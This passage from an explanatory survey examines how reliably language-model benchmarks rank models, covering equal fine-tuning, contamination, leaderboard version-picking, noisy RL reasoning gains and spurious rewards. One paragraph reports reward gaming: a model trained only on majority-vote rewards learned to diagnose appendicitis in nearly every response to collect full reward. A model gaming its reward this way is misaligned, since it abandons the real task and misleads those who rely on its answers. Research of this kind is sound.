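The newer models have a large lead only with multiple choice, so most of the apparent progress on MMLU was probably progress at answering multiple-choice questions. If they had simply memorised the answers, they should have had some lead in both formats. This doesn't rule out contamination in any particular model.

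The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning on 600,000 solved problems teaches a model mathematics as well as the format. The older models could evidently catch up with a fairly small amount of training, but the newer models' skill was still real, and someone who wanted a model to solve such problems in 2024 would have been right to prefer a newer one.

Differences in preparation can also make one developer's methods look better than another's. Without fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 models were clearly ahead of Llama 2 on both benchmarks, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. After equal fine-tuning, accuracy depended mainly on compute, and all three families followed about the same trend. Even with this adjustment, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters roughly matches the older Llama 2 with 70 billion. The two took similar amounts of compute to train, but the smaller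 model is much cheaper to run.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned this adjustment into a general way to compare models. Under train-before-test, every model gets the same fine-tuning on a benchmark's training set before it takes the test. They tried this with 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned each model on each benchmark at three learning rates and kept the version with the best validation score, which gave 1,464 fine-tuned models.

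They then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the measure Liu and colleagues had used for SQuAD. The last row shows perplexity on web text written in 2025, after all the models were released.

| Rankings compared | Average τ, direct evaluation | Average τ, train-before-test |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Natural Questions and each other benchmark | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Nine language-understanding benchmarks | 0.54 | 0.75 |
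| Two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Perplexity and each benchmark | 0.48 | 0.74 |

The 61 models form 1,830 pairs. At a τ of 0.52, about 440 pairs of models change order between two benchmarks, and at 0.76 about 220 do. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Under direct evaluation, the two mathematics benchmarks agreed hardly more than benchmarks on unrelated subjects did.

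Equal preparation also made the models' strengths look less varied. Zhang and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the single number per model that best accounts for the variation in all the scores. It explained 70% of the variation under direct evaluation and 86% after fine-tuning. Among Qwen models alone, the share rose from 74% to 93%. The number itself tends to be higher for models with more pretraining compute.

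For base models, perplexity before any fine-tuning already predicted the rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. This is evidence that fine-tuning doesn't create the agreement by making the models alike. The prediction was much weaker (0.51) for models that had undergone instruction tuning, which tends to make models worse at predicting ordinary text.

Some of the improvement may come from a reduction in noise. Small models often do no better than guessing on a task they have never practised, so their ranking is mostly random. Fine-tuning lifts many of them above chance, which would raise τ even if no model had gained an advantage from familiarity with the task. Zhang and colleagues also left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with fine-tuning, so the figure of 0.76 applies to benchmarks where fine-tuning helps most models.

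### How this compares with the SQuAD results

Train-before-test recreates the conditions of the SQuAD studies, in which researchers retrained every method on each dataset. Liu and colleagues found an average τ of 0.87 between SQuAD and five other human-written datasets, compared with 0.76 under train-before-test. This difference doesn't show that rankings have become less stable, because the SQuAD study covered 20 methods and one type of task, while the newer one covers tasks from grammar to medicine. The similarity between the two figures suggests that much of the disagreement between today's benchmarks comes from differences in how models were prepared, and that benchmarks haven't become much worse at comparing models.

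But the two studies compare different things. Liu and colleagues compared modelling approaches, and a paper that introduces an approach usually describes what changed. Zhang and colleagues compared finished models, which differ in size, design and pretraining data all at once. If one model beats another on all 24 benchmarks after equal fine-tuning, we know it is a better starting point, but not which of its developers' decisions made it better.

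The models also range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a 200-fold difference. Much of the agreement may only reflect that large models beat small ones at nearly everything, just as much of the agreement in the SQuAD study came from the gap between pretrained methods and older ones. An average τ of 0.76 over such a range is weak evidence about whether a one-point difference between two similar models would hold on another benchmark.

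### When there is no training set

Many newer benchmarks have only test questions and no training set for fine-tuning. Models can be fine-tuned on other data, but their scores can then depend on which data is chosen. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the training dataset.

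Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. It works in two stages:

1. Train the model on a single question with a known answer, so that it learns what kind of response the task requires.
2. Have it answer each test question 32 times, treat its most common answer as correct, and reward the responses that agree with it.

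The second stage uses the test questions but not their answers. This would break the usual rules for a benchmark, because the model could adapt to those particular questions. To check for this, Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH500 and tested on the other half, and the scores on the two halves were almost the same. The choice of the single starting example changed accuracy by less than a point.

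The method made model rankings agree more closely across benchmarks, much as fine-tuning does. The rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. On GSM8K, the method took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, while ordinary fine-tuning took 32 times as long.

Wang and Heckel then used their procedure to re-examine published gains in mathematical reasoning. Many papers report that a new training recipe greatly improves a base model such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the published scores, the retrained versions led this base model by 27 points on average. After Wang and Heckel applied their procedure to all the models, the lead almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the retrained versions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's output, kept its advantage.

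Such leads can arise when a published score understates a model's ability. A smaller Llama model had a published score of 0.6% on MATH500, compared with 50.0% for a version trained with a recipe called Oat-Zero. After training on questions without their answers, the two models scored 40.5% and 46.3%. Because the first model improved so much without being shown the answers, it almost certainly had more mathematical ability than its original score suggested.

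The before-and-after comparison is imperfect because the earlier scores come from the original papers and the later ones from Wang and Heckel's tests. Most of the recipes also use reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, so the procedure gives the base model some of the same training. The results therefore show that these recipes add little beyond what brief training on the test questions can achieve, but not that the base model could already reason equally well before that training.

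Both the single worked example and the majority voting that follows it can matter. When Wang and Heckel skipped the example and used only majority voting for one small model on a benchmark of hospital cases, the model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, since it could earn full reward by always giving the same answer. The method also doesn't suit programming tasks, where a majority vote means little because two correct programs may look completely different.

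### Do users care about potential?

People mostly use language models without fine-tuning them. Someone who types a question into a chatbot gains nothing from learning that another model would have given a better answer after fine-tuning. On this view, a developer who prepares a model for common tasks has done useful work, and a test that cancels out the effect of that preparation leaves out part of the model's value to users.

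Zhang and colleagues accept much of this. They say that train-before-test measures a model's potential and should complement direct evaluation, which remains the right measure of how a model performs on release. In *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, Zhang compares direct evaluation to an exam for which some students happen to have taken a relevant course. An employer who needs someone to start tomorrow might reasonably hire one of those students, while an employer with time to train people would want to know who learns fastest.

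They also argue that direct evaluation is less useful to users than it seems. No benchmark exactly matches a user's own task, so its ranking may not carry over, and direct rankings often differ even between benchmarks for the same skill. Many organisations also adapt a model to their own data before using it.

This reply is convincing for people choosing an open model to fine-tune, but much weaker for people who use a commercial model over the internet. Some companies don't easily allow fine-tuning, and the largest model in the study had 14 billion parameters, so there is little evidence about how equal preparation would change the ranking of the leading models. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies, but this doesn't help a user who has to choose a model now.

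### Agreement depends on which models we compare

A claim that two benchmarks agree means little without a list of the models compared. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, collected results for more than 200 models on dozens of benchmarks and recalculated the agreement for different selections of models. Two benchmarks often agreed well over a wide range of models but poorly over the best few. Different benchmarks almost never ranked the top three models in the same order. Models next to each other in a ranking have similar scores, so a small difference between the tests can swap them.

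Comparing benchmarks on only a few models also makes the results unstable. The τ between Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models were compared. A researcher could unintentionally pick a few models that make a new benchmark look almost identical to an established one. Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten randomly chosen models, reporting agreement separately for models of similar strength, and comparing a new benchmark with the average of several others. In their tests, following all of this advice cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

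Studies can also appear to disagree because they use different statistics. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, which it treats as high agreement. *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks Through Perplexity in the Wild* also reports uniformly high correlations, across 32 models and 89 benchmarks. The average of 0.52 under direct evaluation is a Kendall's τ, whereas Epoch AI used Spearman's correlation, which is usually higher for the same rankings. If the scores follow a bell curve, a τ of 0.52 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.71, nearly the same as Epoch AI's median.

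Epoch AI also warns that its correlation figure depends on the range of models included. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two correctly. High correlations across such a wide range are good evidence that models have improved broadly over the years, but poor evidence about which of several models released around the same time is best.

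### Benchmarks with the same label

Users often try to get around these problems by looking only at benchmarks for the skill they need, but this works less well than one would hope. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) built a search tool that finds questions relevant to a described use, such as "solving puzzles", in more than 20 collections of benchmarks. They ranked eight models on the questions it found, and again on an existing benchmark for the same use. They also ranked the models on random samples of the existing benchmark, to see how much disagreement between rankings came from having fewer questions alone.

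For some uses, the two rankings agreed about as well as the sample size allowed, and for others they were partly reversed. The top models on a multiple-choice test of knowledge about Hinduism were nearly the worst on HellaSwag questions about the religion. One HellaSwag item involves choosing the best continuation of a guide to learning about ancient Hinduism, which a model could get right while knowing little about Hindu gods. In other cases, the same word referred to different skills in different benchmarks. For example, one "puzzle" question involves counting coloured objects on a desk, and another involves helping with a crossword.

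With only eight models, any single reversal could be due in large part to chance. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared a larger set of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks whose scores were unreliable or barely differed. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers intended to measure and checked whether model rankings agreed more within groups than between them.

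Benchmarks for abilities such as knowledge and reasoning ranked models similarly, but benchmarks for different abilities agreed about as well as benchmarks for the same ability. A "reasoning" score may measure little about reasoning that a "knowledge" score doesn't. Safety benchmarks with the same label, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often agreed only weakly, and some pairs ranked models in unrelated or even somewhat opposite orders. Desai and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily a defect, because a word like "bias" covers many things that need not occur together.

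The scoring method often mattered more than the subject. Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how well pairs of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would agree. Sharing an answer format and scoring method (coefficient 0.275) predicted agreement more strongly than sharing a subject (0.138). When they classified benchmarks only by whether another language model scored them, sharing a subject no longer helped to predict agreement.

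Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of bias, can be misleading because it may also reflect reasoning ability. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Rankings of models by BBQ accuracy agreed more with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias, so a model that has only become better at reasoning could appear to have become less biased.

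Benchmarks also rank the newest models differently. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) ran nine published tests of persuasiveness on fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average Spearman correlation between the eight most reliable tests was only 0.25, which random variation is unlikely to explain.

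Persuasion benchmarks rank models differently partly because some models refuse to manipulate people. Dementaviciute and colleagues counted a refusal as zero persuasion, so a low score can mean either that a model is bad at persuasion or that it refused to try. Refusals lowered the agreement between tests by about a quarter. Tests of honest argument agreed moderately with one another, but tests of manipulation did not agree with them or with each other. Eight tests are too few to be sure of this pattern.

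### Picking a version to suit the leaderboard

The differences in preparation described so far are mostly side effects of how developers train their models, but developers can also prepare for a particular leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents. Users keep asking new questions, so nobody can memorise the test.

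*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that the ratings can also mislead, because the organisers had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and that random variation in the votes gives each rating a standard error of s. The highest rating will then be about 2s too high on average. With 100 versions it would be about 2.5s too high, so the overestimate grows slowly with the number of versions, as it did for models chosen in advance. It also shrinks once the published version collects enough new votes. A more lasting problem is that the company has chosen the version that Arena voters like best, perhaps for its tone or layout. That preference will persist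 in new votes without making the model more useful elsewhere.

Companies also gain data from taking part in the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with publicly available parameters shared 29.7%. They also trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of this data. Raising its share from zero to 70% more than doubled the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar requests, from 23.5% to 49.9%. This is a case of training on the test task, and the win rate doesn't show how much of the improvement would carry over to other kinds of requests.

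Several of these researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They asked the organisers about unequal treatment in November 2024. The organisers responded the next month by publishing a policy that promised to show models to users at consistent rates, but Singh and colleagues say they still saw differences. They want the organisers to publish every score permanently, including those from private tests, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three.

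A developer could also gain points without changing the model, by adapting the test setup to it. Suppose a model scores 70% on a reasoning test's standard setup and 100% on a setup designed for that model. The 100% would show that the model can solve the whole test under suitable conditions, which matters to anyone who can provide them. The 70% would be the score to compare with other models' standard scores. Comparing the 100% with another model's standard score would repeat the mistake of comparing a tuned method with an untuned baseline, since the other model might also gain many points from a setup designed for it.

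## Fresh mathematics tests for language models and training methods

Researchers have tested language models on newly written mathematics questions, much as they tested SQuAD systems on new questions about Wikipedia. An added concern with language models is that the web text they learn from may include the test questions and their solutions, because the most popular mathematics tests have public test questions, unlike SQuAD.

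### New school problems

GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 school math problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In one, James writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the solver must work out how many pages he writes in a year (3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624).

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems designed to match GSM8K. (This is not the Zhang team behind train-before-test.) People wrote all the problems without help from language models, at a total cost of about $180,000. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one with a given number of steps. Someone else then solved it without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375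 passed every check. The team kept the 1,205 whose answers best matched GSM8K's in size, because models do worse with large numbers.

Comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM1k is only fair if the two sets are equally hard. To test this, Zhang and colleagues showed 19 people groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and rewarded them for spotting the odd one out. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts. Guessing would give 20%, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Fourteen other people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new problems may be slightly easier. Two models whose training text predates GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets, but this is weaker evidence because one of them, GPT-2, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in either set and would have scored near zero on much harder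 problems too.

The team tested about 60 models between April and July 2024. The table shows accuracy for eight of them, with drops calculated before rounding. The last column gives the drop with a different prompt, which takes its worked examples from outside GSM8K and phrases the answer differently.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop, other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 | 5.8 |
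| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 | −1.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7% | 83.5% | −3.8 | 0.1 |

Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and of Mistral's models did worse on the new problems. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, scored about the same on both sets.

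The drop measured for any one model is imprecise. It compares scores on two different sets of questions, so its standard error is nearly two points, and a drop of less than about 3.5 points could be chance. It also depends on the prompt. One version of Phi-3 dropped 4.4 points with the usual prompt but gained half a point with the other. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL scored only 18.7% on GSM8K with the usual prompt and did better on GSM1k, but with the other prompt it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and dropped 6.4 points on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues say that broadly the same model families drop under both prompts, and this pattern is more reliable than any single model's result.

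Drops of this size can change which model scores higher. Math-Shepherd, a small model trained for mathematics, led Claude 3 Opus by 2.4 points on GSM8K but trailed it by 7.0 on GSM1k. But even the models with the largest drops could solve many problems they had never seen. Phi-2 solved half of GSM1k, not far behind a Llama 2 model more than 25 times its size.

### Is memorisation the cause?

A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen in training. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how probable each model found the GSM8K test questions, using the average log-probability per character:

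(1/c) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here the xᵢ are the tokens of the text and c is its number of characters. Dividing by c makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently.

Models that assigned the test questions higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the link was fairly weak, with a rank correlation of 0.36. Mixtral-8x22B gave the questions the lowest probability of any model and its instruction-tuned version gave them the highest, yet their drops were almost the same (2.0 and 2.6 points). The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data and gave the test questions high probability, but their scores hardly dropped. Math-Shepherd gave the questions fairly low probability but had one of the largest drops.

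So contamination probably explains only part of the drops. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collected training problems resembling GSM8K's, or chose which version of a model to release by its GSM8K score. Collecting similar problems would explain a drop only if they were unusually close to GSM8K's, since ordinary training on the test task should help just as much on GSM1k. Choosing a version by its GSM8K score would be adaptive overfitting.

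The strongest models' scores may have held up because their developers kept test questions out of the training data, or because the models were good enough not to need them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without signs of overfitting, and it seems unlikely that Mistral cleaned the data for that model alone. A strong model also has little to gain from memorisation, since memorised answers only help with problems it would otherwise get wrong. If it can solve 93% of new problems, memorisation can add at most seven percentage points. The lack of a drop is therefore good evidence that a model's score is fair, though it only weakly suggests that the model never saw the test.

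Writing new problems by hand is slow. A program can produce fresh questions faster by changing the names and numbers in old ones, as GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) does with GSM8K problems. Testers can generate new versions whenever they need them, so memorised answers don't help. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that tests of this kind cover only a tiny part of the range of possible problems. A model that has memorised how to solve a particular problem could still get every version of it right.

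### Topping a leaderboard with the test answers

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model could score by cheating on HELM Lite, a collection of ten tests whose questions and answers are public. They trained small, old networks on nine of the test sets and left out the tenth. The table compares a version of BART with 69 million parameters to the model that led the leaderboard on each test in May 2025.

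| Test | Best listed model | BART trained on the test sets |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| MMLU | 80.9% | 88.5% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 86.3% | 86.5% |
| OpenBookQA (science, left out of training) | 97.2% | 0.0% |

BART beat the best listed model on all nine tests it had trained on. Its score of zero on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test, is worse than guessing and suggests that it didn't produce answers in the right form. When Hasan and colleagues trained the same network on MMLU alone, it scored 89.7% on MMLU and below 3% on each of the other nine tests.

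It's unsurprising that a network can memorise a few thousand answers, and Hasan and colleagues say they deliberately built the worst case. A leaderboard could catch such a model by adding one private test. A capable model with some test questions mixed into its training data would be much harder to catch, because it would still do well on unseen tests, as most of the GSM1k models did. The experiment doesn't measure how often this kind of contamination happens.

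### Re-running published training methods

GSM1k compares finished models. Other studies have checked whether particular training methods keep their gains on fresh questions, mostly methods based on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The most common version, GRPO, works like this:

1. The model writes a group of solutions to a problem.
2. A program gives each solution a reward r of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if not.
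3. Each solution gets an advantage, A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.
4. Training makes the words in solutions with a positive advantage more likely, and those in the others less likely.

If two of eight solutions are correct, for example, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

In 2025 many papers applied a variant of this method to a small open model and reported a large gain on AIME, an American mathematics competition. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-ran the published models on six mathematics tests with the same hardware and software.

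Each year's AIME has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model gets different questions right on each run. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' main results, the standard deviation between random seeds was mostly between 2 and 7 points on AIME, and they mention 5 to 15 points for an earlier experiment across three tests. With a standard deviation of 4, two models' scores from single runs need to differ by about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Averaging each model's score over ten seeds, as they did for AIME, lowers this to about 3.5 points.

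Other testing details affect scores almost as much. Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, moved scores by up to 15 points. Running one model on different computers moved its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points, and one model scored 22.2% with one testing program and 17.7% with another. These effects could easily account for some published gains. The developers of Open-RS had reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement over the model Open-RS was built on.

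The table shows average accuracy for some of the other models. LIMR and Oat-Zero both started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and the row below them shows Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of that model. FastCuRL and DeepScaleR started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 | 8.7 | 56.2 | 64.3 | 17.3 | 29.0 |
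| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 62.2 | 76.5 | 34.9 | 39.3 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 66.2 | 79.4 | 34.4 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 15.7 | 10.7 | 67.0 | 82.9 | 35.0 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 | 22.3 | 71.5 | 84.9 | 30.5 | 52.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 78.8 | 87.9 | 30.8 | 56.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 76.2 | 87.8 | 31.0 | 55.5 |

DeepScaleR gained about eight points on both the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams. LIMR gained ten points on the 2024 exam but lost 0.9 on the 2025 exam, which Hochlehnert and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting. LIMR beat Alibaba's instruction-tuned model by 15 points on the 2024 exam but trailed it by about three on the 2025 exam, so someone choosing between them from the 2024 results alone would probably have chosen the wrong one.

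### Overfitting, noise or a harder exam?

LIMR's ten-point gain on AIME 2024 is far too large to be explained by variation between seeds, since the standard error of each gain over ten seeds is about 1.6 points.

But variation across seeds only shows how much a score varies on the same 30 questions, not how much it would change with 30 others. Suppose a method's benefit varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 points, because it helps a lot on some and not at all on others. The average benefit over 30 questions then has a standard error of 5.5 points, and the difference between the gains on two exams has a standard error of 7.7 points. LIMR's two gains differ by 10.9 points, or about 1.4 standard errors. On that assumption, two exams aren't enough to establish overfitting. Oat-Zero shows the same pattern as LIMR, but it was tested on the same exams, so this is not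 independent confirmation.

The 2025 exam also seems harder, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 20.7% to 8.7% before any reinforcement learning. On a harder exam, a slightly better model can solve fewer additional questions. If LIMR had improved on the original model by the same proportion in both years, it would have scored about 12.9% in 2025, a gain of about four points. The measured change was about three standard errors below that, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the result either.

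LIMR's results on other tests are evidence that its method did not merely fit AIME 2024. It gained 12.2 points on MATH500, 10.3 on OlympiadBench, 17.6 on Minerva and a smaller amount on AMC. The gain therefore held on five of the six tests, but some of these may share a problem with AIME 2024, because their questions were also public before Qwen2.5-Math appeared.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also suspect overfitting in FastCuRL, because its gain was not clearly significant on AIME 2025. This is weak evidence, since FastCuRL gained 7.6 points on AIME 2024 and 4.7 on AIME 2025, and the difference between those gains is about one standard error of that difference. A method that helps equally on two exams can easily pass a significance test on one and miss it on the other.

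OpenThinker2, which learned from worked solutions rather than rewards, scored far higher than the first OpenThinker on the AIME exams from 2024 (53.0% against 30.5%) and 2025 (41.0% against 26.0%). But it scored lower on MATH500 (81.6% against 88.3%) and OlympiadBench (46.9% against 55.6%). Hochlehnert and colleagues note that OpenThinker2's developers had left these two tests out of their announcement, and suggest that the developers chose the training data to suit the tests they reported. Testing only on the newer AIME exam would have missed the lower scores, because OpenThinker2 kept its lead there.

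Otherwise, models trained on worked solutions kept their gains on AIME 2025 better than most models trained with reinforcement learning. The comparison isn't entirely fair to reinforcement learning, because the worked solutions came from larger and stronger models, while the rewards depend only on whether a model's own answers are right.

### Rewards that carry no information

If scores improve because a model learns which solutions are correct, training it with wrong rewards should fail. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried several kinds of reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH500 in their tests before this training. The table shows how much each reward added to that score.

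| What the program rewarded | Gain on MATH500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Solutions picked by coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer inside a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards, but only in Qwen models. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. The gains also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score and correct rewards added 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, correct rewards did clearly better than all the others, which changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

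Shao and colleagues think training brought out a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its solution, although it has no way to run the code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers to MATH500, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training with random rewards, it wrote code in over 90% of its answers. Forcing its answers to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

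Shao and colleagues attribute random rewards' ability to strengthen a model's habits to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far a word's probability can usefully move in one round. The advantages from random rewards average zero, so without clipping the pushes on each word should cancel out. If the limit is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.5 has a range of 0.4 to 0.6. When random pushes take it above that range, clipping cancels further upward pushes but not downward ones, so on average it comes back down. When it falls below the range, clipping cancels only further downward pushes, so on average it comes back up. A word with a probability of 0.85 would have an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so clipping can cancel only downward pushes. Words that were already likely therefore become more likely. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably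 produced a gain.

In a February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues say that such gains do not reflect genuine improvements in capability. The conference version recommends random rewards as a control experiment. If a new reward improves results little more than random rewards do, the new reward itself probably isn't what helped. Kaushik and Lipton similarly advise testing reading-comprehension models without the passage.

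### A low starting score

Part of the effect may come from how researchers measured the starting model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and found that most reported starting scores well below those from Alibaba or from standardised tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model was worse than the original when properly tested. Prabhu also worked on the study by Hochlehnert and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent.

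For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, Shao and colleagues started from 49.4%, while Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Relative to the higher score, training with random rewards added 6.5 points and training with correct rewards added 14.2. The gain from correct rewards is then about twice the gain from random ones, instead of only a third larger. This calculation is rough, because the trained models might also score higher in the other set-up. But it suggests that much of the original gain came from getting the model to answer in a suitable form, which a better prompt can do without training. Here too, a carefully prepared method was compared with a poorly prepared baseline.

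### Did Qwen already know the answers?

Another explanation, offered by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, is that Qwen had seen the test questions in training. They gave models the first part of a problem and let them continue. One MATH500 problem asks for how many positive integers n > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the problem word for word and then correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different problem.

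The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a problem, reproduced the rest exactly. The last column shows LIMR's gain over Qwen2.5-Math-7B in the tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues.

| Test | Completed by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Completed by Llama 3.1 8B | LIMR's gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 12.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% | 10.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.9 |
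| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.0% | 17.6 |

There is strong evidence of contamination in MATH500 and AIME 2024. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH500 problems when shown only the first 60% of each problem, but it could complete none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a test released in May 2025.

LIMR's results on the two AIME exams are consistent with contamination, but memorised questions can't account for all of its improvement. Its largest gain came on Minerva, where the model could complete hardly any problems. Better formatting may explain that gain, since the original model scored only 17.3% there, while Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 35.0%.

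Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic, such as long expressions with fractions and squares. Few answers would be exactly right, so they gave partial credit. For an answer a and a correct value b, the reward was

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

plus a tiny constant in the second denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An answer of 199.5 to a problem whose answer is 200 earns about 0.75. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and ended up above the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and rewarding bad answers quickly ruined the model.

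Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination was the main reason random rewards had worked. The experiment supports this, but it changed more than the age of the questions. It used long decimal arithmetic, which is very different from competition problems, and writing Python that never runs may help less with such arithmetic. The rewards also differed from the usual right-or-wrong ones.

### Replies to the contamination explanation

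*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines why Qwen needed training to produce the answers if it had already memorised them. Based on an analysis of the model's internals, the paper argues that training on uninformative rewards activates shortcuts to memorised answers.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, think contamination can't be the whole explanation, since they report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well. They also argue that clipping can't be the direct cause of the gains, because it makes a model more confident without giving it useful information. In their account, random rewards do less damage to a strong model because it writes fewer wrong solutions, so fewer are rewarded by accident.

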